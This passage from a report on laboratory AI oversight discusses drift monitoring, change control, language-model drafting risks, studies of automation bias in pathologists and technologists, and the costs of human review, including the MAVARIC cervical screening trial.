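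After each update, the old and new versions should be compared on the same stored images. If they disagree on 18 of 500 smears, an expert can start with those 18. The results for the other 482 may still be wrong, but the update has not made them worse. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a tool's code may change a dozen times before a conventional trial reports its results, so evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

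US manufacturers can agree some changes with the FDA in advance. *From scanner to scalpel* describes these predetermined change control plans, which specify the changes and how they will be developed, validated and introduced. Such a plan makes an update more orderly for the regulator, but the laboratory still needs notice and time to test it. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of pathology tools, advises settling responsibility for change control before deployment.

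The laboratory should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. It might suspend the classifier after a failed control until staff find the cause, or return all smears to manual reading after a missed leukaemia. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* proposes agreeing on escalation routes beforehand so that monitoring results reach named decision-makers. After withdrawing the tool, staff must work out which earlier reports need rechecking. Dated records of tool versions and control results can help them narrow the search to the period since the last good control.

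### Interrupting and correcting a system

Intervenability is the requirement that users can interrupt, correct or temporarily change what an automated system does. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes it from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down, and from reconfiguration, which changes it permanently.

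His example is the automatic brake in trucks. Some drivers turn it off near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to turn it back on. An intervention button would suspend the brake for a set time and signal when it came back on. A laboratory could apply the same principle to automatic release. If a technologist suspends release for one batch of doubtful smears, the software should keep running in the background, limit the change to that batch and show clearly when normal operation resumes.

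Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. For decisions about individual cases, the easiest is to reject the output and wait for more information. Correcting the decision takes a little more effort, and changing a threshold for one case takes more still. Beyond that, users can experiment with settings, change how certain future cases are handled, or intervene in several linked processes at once. Herrmann has not tested this ranking, which he derived from a theory of how people plan their actions.

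Herrmann thinks interventions should be exceptions, and that if users keep making the same correction, someone should reconfigure or replace the system. That fits poorly with full review, in which technologists correct labels all day. But he also wants the system to record interventions so that people can improve it, and Gitau proposed using correction records the same way.

### What language models add

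A cell classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, but a language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same blood results can produce a different comment each time. One good draft is therefore weak evidence that the model handles a case reliably. If a model makes a certain mistake in 10 percent of its drafts for a case, staff need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

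Staff also need a list of points that a comment must include and claims that it must not make, because they cannot score it against one correct label. For example, a comment must not assert iron deficiency when nobody has measured the patient's iron stores. Penn LDI describes the hazard as false or missing information. Missing information is harder to catch in review because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

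Software design can solve some of these problems. The software can copy test values from the laboratory's records so that the model never writes them, and it can restrict the model to approved sentences for common patterns. These limits remove some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

Many laboratories would use a model that runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor may change the model or the instructions it receives, or retire the version the laboratory tested. A contract can require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The laboratory should still run a set of stored cases regularly and repeat its verification when the vendor moves to a new version, even if the interface looks the same.

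### What has gone wrong so far

Few published accounts describe drift in laboratory AI already in routine use. The malaria case described earlier documents a finding missed by a blood-smear analyser, but it doesn't show a tool getting worse over time. The lack of reports is only weakly reassuring, because laboratories can't report drift they don't measure, and the interview study that produced the service-manual idea found that monitoring of healthcare AI was not well developed.

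A South Korean case shows how a model with a serious flaw can pass an accuracy test. ADLM's *Large-scale study points to potential -- and challenges -- of using machine learning* (2026) describes a model for a blood test that detects rare tumours in or near the adrenal glands. Se-eun Koo and Soo-Youn Lee used records of 20,516 adults tested at Samsung Medical Center between 2011 and 2024. Of the 19,797 without a tumour, 25.2 percent had raised levels that could produce a false positive. Including patients' kidney and urine results, medications and other diseases seemed to improve the test's accuracy from good to excellent.

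While trying out a prototype app, the researchers found that much of the improvement came from a shortcut the model had learned, which was to use whether test results were present or missing. Doctors who already suspected a tumour had ordered extra tests, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion.

This was a near miss, because the hospital never used the model on patients. A technologist reviewing one patient's output could hardly have spotted the shortcut. Ordinary local verification might also have missed it, because the same doctors' ordering habits would have shaped the test data. The researchers found it by examining what the model relied on, which supports doing more work at the design stage. The case also weakens any claim that a laboratory's standard checks are enough.

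### Laboratory regulation as a model for other medical AI

Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, propose regulating AI-based clinical decision support in a similar way to laboratory testing. They think current rules are not enough to ensure safety at the bedside and want both federal bodies and hospitals involved. According to Penn LDI, they value three features of CLIA: an accountable director, constant verification, and written policies with records. Oversight also increases with risk, from little for a home pregnancy test to much more for a cancer test.

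The proposal would extend responsibility to companies that host clinical AI. It would also cover systems that hospitals build for themselves, which most academic centres regard as exempt from FDA oversight, according to Gary Weissman, one of the three who proposed it. The change would be smaller for a blood-smear classifier, because a laboratory director is already responsible for the results.

ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, a policy report of July 2026, develops a similar idea in 11 recommendations. ADLM objects that hospitals often leave AI to IT departments, research groups or vendors, with nobody clearly responsible for checking it. It calls for oversight in proportion to risk, independent verification and validation before use, and monitoring afterwards. A tool can pass verification but fail validation, because verification tests whether it meets its stated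 specifications, while validation tests whether it is good enough for its clinical purpose.

ADLM also calls for external quality assessment of AI, similar to proficiency testing, and for comparable test results across laboratories, so that a model trained on results from one method does not make errors on results from another. It recommends staff training, research on patient outcomes, and payment for governing a tool as well as for its output. People remain accountable however much the laboratory automates. In its September reply to the CLIA request, ADLM (2026) argued that AI tools should meet the same requirements for expertise, quality systems, validation and monitoring as traditional tests.

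Both proposals come from people who run or represent laboratories, and both would give laboratories a larger role. They rest on an analogy between AI and laboratory tests, which is strong for tools that measure or classify specimens. However, no trial has compared hospitals that govern AI this way with hospitals that do not. The proposals' strongest practical argument is that laboratories already have the staff roles, records and inspections that other departments would have to create.

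### Withheld data, small laboratories and unforeseen cases

A laboratory can measure how often a classifier is right without knowing how it works. But if staff do not know what the developer left out of the training data, they have to guess which rare cells to test, and the tool's blind spots are much harder to find. ADLM notes that buyers may have limited access to information about training data, known limitations and later modifications, and in a February statement it urged vendors to give laboratories the data and technical resources they need to verify an algorithm independently (ADLM, 2026). Until vendors do so, a laboratory's main leverage is to refuse the purchase. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* raises the same problem about human review, since the reviewer depends on a system that often neither they nor their institution can verify.

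Small laboratories have too few samples as well as too few staff. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) notes that local oversight demands substantial expertise, infrastructure and staff. A laboratory with 50 smears a week instead of 400 would have to set the drift chart's action line at about 23 percent, so its correction rate would need to more than double to trigger an alarm in a single week. It could pool its data with other laboratories, but the average may then hide a fault in one scanner. Shared sets of difficult slides would help more with verification, provided each laboratory scanned them on its own equipment. Herman and colleagues acknowledge that how to fund such oversight is an open question.

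The hardest objection to answer is that a hazard table contains only the hazards someone thought of. A tool that abstains when it is unsure will still report a confident error, whereas a technologist may notice that a cell looks odd. Few supporters of design and quality control would therefore remove the reviewer from difficult diagnoses, and ADLM calls human oversight particularly important when the consequences are serious. Reviewers also supply much of the information that the quality system uses. When a technologist catches a cell that nobody had planned for, the laboratory can add it to the stored test cases and the developer can train the next version on it. A laboratory that cut back review too far would find fewer of these cases.

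## Do reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Suppose a tool misses 5 percent of abnormal specimens and a technologist checks every result. If the technologist catches 90 percent of those misses, the laboratory reports 0.5 percent of its abnormal specimens as normal. If trust in the tool cuts the catch rate to 50 percent, the share rises to 2.5 percent, which is 200 more specimens for every 10,000 abnormal ones.

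The tool is equally good in both cases, so the outcome depends on how independent of it the reviewer stays. Average accuracy can hide this. A technologist who finds 90 percent of abnormal specimens alone misses 10 percent, while even the over-trusting reviewer misses only 2.5 percent with the tool, provided they never overrule it when it is right. A study that compared only these two totals would report a clear improvement without showing that the reviewer had missed half of the tool's errors.

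A reviewer can miss the same abnormal cells as the AI for two reasons. The cells may be so rare, crushed or blurred that the reviewer would have missed them anyway. Or the reviewer would have recognised them, but the AI's answer changed their mind. To tell which happened, researchers have to compare the same person's answers on the same case with and without the AI.

### Twenty-eight experts and a tumour-cell estimate

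When automation bias leads someone to accept a wrong answer, researchers call it an error of commission. Anchoring is subtler, because a number or label that someone has seen shifts their judgment towards it even if they don't adopt it outright.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of commission and anchoring in 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a small image of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests require a minimum amount of tumour DNA. An overestimate may lead the laboratory to test a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

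Each expert judged 20 image patches without AI and, two weeks later, judged them again with a prediction from a working AI model. In each round, half the patches came with a ten-second countdown. The model was very accurate on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. Errors in the table are in percentage points, and the last row gives the weight experts put on the AI's prediction, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

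| | No time pressure | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error, with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgments | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Weight given to the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI reduced the average error by a statistically significant amount. Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may account for some of the reduction.

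Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted an expert's judgment as overturned if the first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold, but the AI's prediction and the expert's AI-aided estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7 percent.

The figure is easy to misread because its denominator includes estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the expert had been wrong from the start. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, presents it as 7 of every 100 cases in which the pathologist was initially correct. The most useful denominator would be the number of cases in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong, but the paper does not give it. If there were 140 such cases, for example, wrong advice would have prevailed in 27 percent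 of them.

Experts also switched to the AI's side of the line 29 times when the AI was right and they had been wrong. The 38 harmful switches slightly outnumbered these helpful ones at the 25 percent line, even though the average error fell. With only 67 switches in total, chance could explain the difference. Ordinary inconsistency may also account for some of the harmful switches, because an expert who says 23 percent may say 27 percent two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure this.

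### How much weight the advice carried

Rosbach and colleagues modelled anchoring as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

Across all the estimates, the weight experts gave to the AI's prediction, *w*, was about 0.44. An expert with an estimate of 20 percent who saw an AI prediction of 40 percent would end up at about 29 percent, crossing the 25 percent threshold without ever accepting the AI's figure.

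Giving advice nearly half the weight can be sensible if the adviser is competent and independent, but the experts also moved towards bad advice, which is more worrying. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. They were therefore fairly good at telling better estimates from worse ones, but still moved almost a third of the way towards the worse ones. These weights may overstate the AI's influence, because two estimates of the same image tend to agree somewhat anyway.

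Wrong advice did not prevail more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, and a countdown on each image is an imperfect substitute for the pressure of a backlog of specimens.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI, with reliance falling by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up through four bands of experience. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. Reliance was higher when experts were more confident in their aided estimates, and average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had the AI. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of careful checking. Relying less on the AI also has a drawback, because experts who discount it will do so even when it is right.

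The 7 percent figure first appeared in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). That paper reports the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

The 7 percent excludes cases in which the expert was already wrong and the AI made the same mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. It reinforces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. The researchers found that experts aligned more closely with the AI's advice when it matched their own flawed judgment.

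Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, but it strengthened anchoring in the 2026 paper. Both papers involved 28 experts estimating tumour-cell percentages, so they may not be independent.

A technologist in a blood laboratory might mistake a small blast for a lymphocyte and then see that the AI has labeled it a lymphocyte too. The AI's label looks like a second opinion, so the technologist has less reason to show the cell to a colleague. Full review offers little protection against this shared error because the technologist and the AI agree.

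### What people did when told how the algorithm worked

In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) asked 116 pathologists and pathology students to grade 12 prostate biopsies online using the Gleason system, which rates prostate cancer by how abnormal its glands look. Participants worked without AI, with AI recommendations, or with AI recommendations plus information about the AI's accuracy and how it reached decisions.

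Accuracy was 92 percent with AI and 87 percent without. The information about the algorithm made no significant difference. People who thought AI was useful in general relied on the tool more, but their reliance was not related to their opinion of this particular tool. That is a problem for any plan that depends on reviewers adjusting their vigilance after reading a tool's documentation.

The paper gives an odds ratio of 13.30 for the improvement of five percentage points. The two percentages alone imply a ratio of about 1.7, so the published figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors. CAP TODAY notes that the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group, did not verify credentials and tested only one task. The experiment is reasonable evidence that advice raises average accuracy, but the 92 percent figure does not measure how often participants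 rejected a wrong recommendation.

### Counting the errors that pathologists caught

A French study comes closest to measuring the catch rate in the opening example. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx, with and without AI. The order of the two readings was random, and they were at least two weeks apart. The AI classified each slide as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that may precede cancer.

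The pathologists found 82.7 percent of carcinomas without the AI and 88.8 percent with it. The AI alone found 84.6 percent, missing 6 of the 39 carcinoma slides. Eight pathologists read each of those six slides, so together they had 48 chances to correct the AI. The table shows the results, calculated from the published totals.

| Assisted readings of carcinoma slides | AI found the carcinoma | AI missed it | Total |
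|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist found it | 248 | 29 | 277 |
| Pathologist missed it | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Total | 264 | 48 | 312 |

The pathologists caught about 60 percent of the AI's misses. They also overruled it in about 6 percent of the readings in which it had correctly found a carcinoma, calling the slide high-grade dysplasia instead. (The paper lists 15 such readings, but its total of 35 misses requires 16.) The opening example left out this second source of error. If *m* is the share of abnormal cases the AI misses, *c* the share of those misses the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct findings the reviewer wrongly overrules, then:

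share missed = *m* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*) × *o*

For the larynx slides, this gives about 6 percent from shared misses and 5 percent from wrong overrulings.

Trust in the AI seems to explain only a minority of the shared misses. In five of the 19, the pathologist had apparently found the carcinoma when reading the same slide alone. The other 14 seem to have been missed because the slides were hard for both the pathologist and the AI. The six slides had problems such as crushed tissue, an awkward angle of cut, or a carcinoma beneath a normal surface. Still, the five readings matter a great deal, because the pathologist had already shown they could recognise the cancer.

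How often reviewers disagree with an AI is a poor measure of how often they catch its errors. The pathologists disagreed with the AI in 32 percent of assisted readings, but they corrected a mistake in only about 30 percent of those disagreements. A laboratory that treats overrides as evidence of careful review would need to check how many of them were correct.

### Larger effects on harder cases

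Other experiments suggest that wrong AI advice does more harm when a case is hard or a reader is inexperienced. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) compared pathologists' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion.

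| Readers and cases | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists, easier liver cancers | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Pathologists, harder liver cancers | 94.7% | 31.0% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |

Without the AI, the pathologists were right on 76 percent of the harder liver cancers. If their two accuracy rates on those cases, one for when the AI was right and one for when it was wrong, stayed the same, the AI would have to be right about 71 percent of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. Above that point, their average accuracy would be higher with the AI, although they would still be wrong on most of the cases the AI got wrong.

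The falls in accuracy probably overstate the harm from trusting the AI. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the 76 percent covers all the harder cases, including those that were easy for the AI. The mammography experiment used a simulated AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. That 30 percent error rate is far above what a laboratory should accept, yet even very experienced readers went wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

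### What studies of authorised tools measured

Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, marks the area of a biopsy image most likely to contain cancer. The FDA evaluated a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 images with and without the tool. Of these images, 171 showed cancer. CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021) reports that the tool improved cancer detection by 7.3 percent on average.

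The tool's design gives the pathologist some independence. RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database* quotes an FDA statement that the tool points to an area for further review if the pathologist has not identified that area "on initial review".

FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)* adds that the pathologist makes the final diagnosis and should not base it solely on the algorithm's output. The 7.3 percent is an average, so it does not show how often pathologists followed the tool when it was wrong.

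Other prostate studies also don't show whether pathologists correct the AI's errors. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, had 14 observers grade 160 biopsies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement with expert grades rose from 0.799 to 0.872 with AI. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) compared an AI with 11 pathologists. The AI found all 109 malignant slides but misclassified 3 of 41 benign ones. Because the pathologists worked without the AI, the study cannot show whether they would have corrected those three errors.

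User satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether reviewers catch the AI's errors. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), every pathologist surveyed at the end said they would use the AI in all or most of their practice, but they were a self-selected group with an interest in AI. In the tumour-cell experiment, greater confidence in aided work was associated with heavier reliance on the AI.

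### The thin evidence on technologists

Most of these readers were physicians, and few studies have tested the technologists who would do much of the reviewing. The most relevant is *Artificial intelligence of digital morphology analyzers improves the efficiency* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a haematology study that tested five junior and five intermediate technologists on 102 blood smears that had triggered an analyser's review rules. The technologists classified the cells with the AI's labels in view, then classified them again after the researchers had shuffled the images and removed the labels. Two senior technologists supplied the reference answers.

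| Share of cells correctly identified | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blasts, junior technologists | 64.6% | 79.8% |
| Blasts, intermediate technologists | 78.1% | 87.3% |
| Abnormal lymphocytes, junior technologists | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Abnormal lymphocytes, intermediate technologists | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The AI clearly helped, but junior technologists using it still missed a fifth of the blasts. It helped them least with abnormal lymphocytes, which it identified poorly. When they labeled a cell an abnormal lymphocyte, they were right 47.7 percent of the time without the AI and 46.5 percent with it, because two of the five juniors did worse with the AI. The paper's cell totals do not add up exactly, so differences that small deserve little weight.

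Xing and colleagues warn that a wrong AI label can lead to a wrong result, especially when the user lacks training. They do not report how often the technologists accepted wrong labels. AI-assisted technologists spent an average of 55 seconds on a smear of about 200 cells, or roughly a quarter of a second per cell. That may be enough to scan a group of ordinary neutrophils, but it leaves little time for doubtful cells.

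Two evaluations of blood-cell and marrow analysers show that human review can correct some errors. In *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser* (2025), the software probably overcounted mature neutrophils in leukaemia samples, and review corrected the bias. *Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology* (2026) found the software's initial classification less consistent for blasts and lymphoid cells, which reviewers could reassess on screen. Reviewers may check more carefully when they know the software is being evaluated than they do in routine work.

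In cytology, the FDA record for the Genius cervical system covers 1,994 slides from four sites. Sensitivity for atypical cells or worse was 91.7 percent with Genius and 90.1 percent with manual reading, and specificity was 91.0 and 92.2 percent respectively. Because these figures measure the reader and the software together, they do not show how often the algorithm failed to select the abnormal cells and how often the reader failed to recognise abnormal cells that the algorithm had selected. The studies of older imagers described earlier found the second kind of failure more common.

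The urine-plate study described earlier cannot show whether microbiologists would correct a wrong reading, because they worked without seeing the software's answers.

### Reading the specimen before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct way to protect reviewers' independence is to have them record an answer before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants did this before seeing a heatmap and the AI's decision. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

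The loss is much smaller than the gaps of 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment, so reading before seeing the AI's advice looks promising. But the comparison does not show that the order caused the difference, because the tasks and readers differed, and the mammography figures compare different images rather than the same reader's answers before and after advice.

Reading the sample before seeing the AI's answer also cannot prevent false confirmation. A technologist who has wrongly recorded "lymphocyte" may become more certain when the software makes the same mistake. But the recorded answer lets the laboratory see whether the AI changed the technologist's mind, which it cannot see in a concurrent workflow.

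### Showing uncertainty and explanations

In the larynx study, the screen showed low confidence scores for all six carcinomas the AI missed. The less experienced pathologists still followed some of the AI's worst answers, including calls of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia, even though participants had received a written guide and a video tutorial. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence cases but did not test one.

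Abstention might work better than a warning, because a reader cannot follow a label that the software withholds. It would have removed the wrong label from all six slides, but it would probably have prevented only the five misses by pathologists who had found the carcinoma on their own. It would also have withheld any correct labels with low scores.

Casu argues that showing which parts of a slide influenced the AI makes its advice harder to accept passively. The evidence so far does not support this. Information about the algorithm made no difference in the Gleason experiment. In the tumour-cell experiment, wrong advice still overturned correct judgments even though the screen marked the detected cells and showed typical examples. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may even have increased trust. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also cite a mammography study by Rezazade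 Mehrizi and colleagues, which suggested that more explanation did not reduce over-reliance.

Some kinds of explanation may still help. For example, a picture that helps a technologist compare a doubtful cell with a known blast may be more useful than a heatmap. But a developer who claims that an explanation makes review safer should test it on cases where the AI is wrong.

### Planted errors and second readers

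A laboratory could put stored images with deliberately wrong AI labels into the reviewers' queue and count how many labels they correct. Casu, chief medical officer of a company that develops pathology AI, recommends a similar exercise for training, using cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong. He argues for it from human-factors research but presents no test of it.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Twenty would be enough to reveal a serious problem, since a reviewer who catches 90 percent would correct 18 on average, and one who catches 50 percent would correct 10. Distinguishing 90 percent from 80 percent would take about 200 errors in each group. The laboratory would have to keep the planted cases out of patients' records and plant them rarely, since reviewers who expect them often will be more alert than usual.

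A second reader helps only if they are also independent. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of the AI's misses would catch 75 percent between them, cutting the 2.5 percent in the opening example to 1.25 percent. If both see the same wrong label, they are more likely to miss the same cases. In the larynx study, agreement between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736 when they used the AI. Higher agreement is good when the AI is right, but it also means a second assisted reading adds less new information. The second reader should therefore see neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's.

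### A study that would settle the question

The easiest next step is to reanalyse existing data. For each cell, Xing and colleagues probably have the AI's label, the reference answer, and each technologist's aided and unaided answers. They could use these to calculate how often technologists corrected the AI's wrong labels, and how often they abandoned a correct unaided answer for a wrong label.

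A decisive trial would randomly assign technologists to see the AI's labels from the start, see them only after recording their own answer, or work without them. They would read realistic smears at a normal workload, with AI errors about as common as in routine use. Technologists would also read some smears twice without AI, so that researchers could measure their ordinary inconsistency and subtract it. The trial should report average accuracy, the share of AI errors that reviewers caught, and the share of correct AI answers that they wrongly changed.

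Such a trial would be large but feasible. To detect a difference between catch rates of 90 and 80 percent, each group would need to encounter about 200 AI errors. If the AI is wrong on 2 percent of smears, that means 10,000 readings per group, or 500 each for 20 technologists. The trial would need more readings than this, because readings by the same person or of the same smear are not independent. It should also run for months, to show whether technologists check less carefully as confirming the AI's results becomes routine.

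## What human review costs and what it saves

A laboratory can usually catch more errors if it spends more on review, for example by giving technologists longer for each specimen or paying for a second, independent reader. Cost-effectiveness analysis evaluates such choices mainly by the incremental ratio, which is the extra cost of one option over another divided by the extra benefit. If slower reading costs $1,000 more and finds two more abnormal specimens, the ratio is $500 per additional abnormal specimen found. Whether that is good value depends on how much harm missing an abnormal specimen would do.

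### The cost of one result

The average cost of a result is roughly:

*a* + (*r* × *t* × *w*) + *E* + (*F* / *N*)

- *a* is the software's fee per specimen.
- *r* is the share of specimens that a person reviews, *t* is the minutes each review takes, and *w* is the cost of a minute of staff time.
- *E* is the expected cost of errors per specimen. For each kind of error, the laboratory multiplies how often it happens by what it costs, including unnecessary follow-up after a false alarm.
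- *F* is the yearly cost of scanners, verification and monitoring, and *N* is the number of specimens a year.

In an invented laboratory, a minute of a technologist's time costs $0.75. The table leaves out errors and fixed costs.

| | Calculation | Cost per specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading | 6 minutes × $0.75 | $4.50 |
| Full review of AI output | $1.00 fee + 3 minutes × $0.75 | $3.25 |
| Selective review of 40% | $1.00 fee + 0.4 × 3 minutes × $0.75 | $1.90 |

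Selective review costs $1.35 less per specimen than full review, or $1,350 less per 1,000. In the earlier comparison of 1,000 specimens, it also missed 2.85 more abnormal ones on average. Selective review therefore saves money overall only if a missed case costs less than about $474 ($1,350 / 2.85). This is also the incremental ratio for full review, in dollars per additional abnormal specimen found.

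A few serious cases can push the average cost of a miss well above that. Suppose 99 in 100 missed cases are mild and cost $50 each, and the other is a leukaemia whose late diagnosis costs $100,000. The average miss then costs about $1,050, which makes full review cheaper.

The $1,350 saving is also probably too high, because software tends to release the specimens that people read fastest. Suppose that under full review staff spend 2 minutes on each of the 600 specimens that the software would release and 4.5 minutes on each of the other 400. The average is still 3 minutes, but selective review now costs $2.35 per specimen and saves only $900 per 1,000. It therefore saves money overall only if a missed case costs less than about $316.

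A laboratory can estimate the cost of slower reading in the same way. In the PA Labs study, cytotechnologists took 1.3 minutes longer per slide at their usual pace than at their fastest, and their miss rate for abnormal slides was 3.2 percentage points lower. For 1,000 slides, 100 of them abnormal, the slower pace would cost an extra $975 at $0.75 a minute and find about three more abnormal slides, at roughly $300 each. The difference in miss rates could have been due to chance, so the real cost of each additional abnormal slide found could be much higher.

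### How volume changes the answer

LabMedica's *Compact AI-Powered Microscope Enables Rapid Cost-Effective Cancer Scoring* (2025) reports that a conventional whole-slide scanner costs more than $100,000. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory pays $100,000 for a scanner, uses it for five years, and spends $20,000 a year on maintenance, verification and monitoring. Its fixed costs are then $40,000 a year.

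| Specimens a year | Manual reading | Full review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $4.50 | $11.25 | $9.90 |
| 20,000 | $4.50 | $5.25 | $3.90 |
| 100,000 | $4.50 | $3.65 | $2.30 |

Full review becomes cheaper than manual reading at 32,000 specimens a year, and selective review at about 15,400. Selective review costs $1.35 less per specimen than full review at every volume, because both need the same equipment. Volume therefore largely determines whether the tool is worth buying, and the cost of a missed case determines how much of its output people should review.

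The number of released specimens a laboratory has to audit depends on the error rate it wants to rule out and hardly at all on how many specimens it handles. Auditing 1,200 specimens at 3 minutes each costs $2,700. That is 40 percent of what selective review saves each year compared with full review at a laboratory that handles 5,000 specimens a year, but only 2 percent at one that handles 100,000.

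Saving time also does not always save money. Saving three minutes on each of 5,000 specimens a year frees 250 hours, or about an hour per working day, but a small laboratory that needs a technologist on shift anyway pays the same wages. At 100,000 specimens a year, the saving is 5,000 hours, nearly three full-time posts. Where a laboratory cannot fill its vacancies, an hour saved may be worth more than the technologist's wage for that hour, because the technologist can do work that would otherwise wait.

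### What the MAVARIC trial found

MAVARIC, an English trial of assisted cervical screening, tested these trade-offs on real slides. Kitchener and colleagues randomly assigned about a third of the slides to manual reading only. Staff at one large laboratory read the rest both manually and with the help of a machine, either the ThinPrep imager or FocalPoint. The National Institute for Health Research, a public body, funded the trial.

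The main outcome was CIN2+, meaning moderate precancerous change or worse. CIN3+ means severe precancerous change or worse.

| | Manual | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for CIN2+, relative to manual | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Slides a first reader gets through in a day | | 60–80% more |
| Average cost per case of CIN2+ found | £2,838 | £2,892 |
| Average cost per case of CIN3+ found | £4,775 | £4,762 |

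Assisted reading was 6.3 percentage points less sensitive for CIN2+. It let readers get through 60 to 80 percent more slides, which means about 38 to 44 percent less time on each, but the cost per detected case was almost the same. The companies' prices for the equipment used up much of the saving, and there were fewer detected cases to spread the cost over.

Assisted reading found about 92 cases for every 100 that manual reading found, so near-equal average costs do not make the two methods equally good value. At the average costs in the table, finding those cases would cost £283,800 with manual reading and about £266,100 with assisted reading, so the eight extra cases would cost about £2,200 each. The trial's executive summary gives this incremental cost per case as £5,000 in one place and £2,500 in another, without explaining the difference.

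Kitchener and colleagues also modelled the effect over women's lifetimes. They estimated that manual reading, in which people read whole slides, cost £20,000 to £30,000 per additional year of life. In that range, England's health-technology body would neither accept nor reject a treatment on cost alone.

In this trial, leaving the clearest fifth of slides unread had a stronger economic case than helping people read faster. When FocalPoint set aside slides as needing no further review, the laboratory saved money even after paying for the equipment. Restricting this category to routine screening samples would have reduced the share of detected CIN2+ missed in this category from 3.1 percent to less than 1 percent. Kitchener and colleagues thought this approach could save staff time even if the laboratory kept some quick manual checks for quality control.

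Staff generally found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to read manually. The cost per case does not include this monotony, which could affect accuracy and how long people stay in the job.

### What has changed since MAVARIC

MAVARIC tested imagers that predate the Genius system, so it is out of date as a guide to equipment. *A bibliometric analysis and visualization of trends in cervical cancer screening technologies*, a 2026 review, cites a validation study in which Genius cut the average time per case from 5.9 to 3.2 minutes. At $0.75 a minute, that saves about $2.03 per case, out of which a laboratory must pay for the software and for scanning every slide. The review also says that agreement with the original diagnosis was higher with Genius (62.1 percent) than with a conventional microscope (55.8 percent).

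Since 2017, the Dutch cervical screening programme has tested first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Laboratories read slides only from women who carry a high-risk type, so the fixed costs are spread over fewer slides. A larger share of those slides is abnormal, so readers can stop after the selected fields less often.

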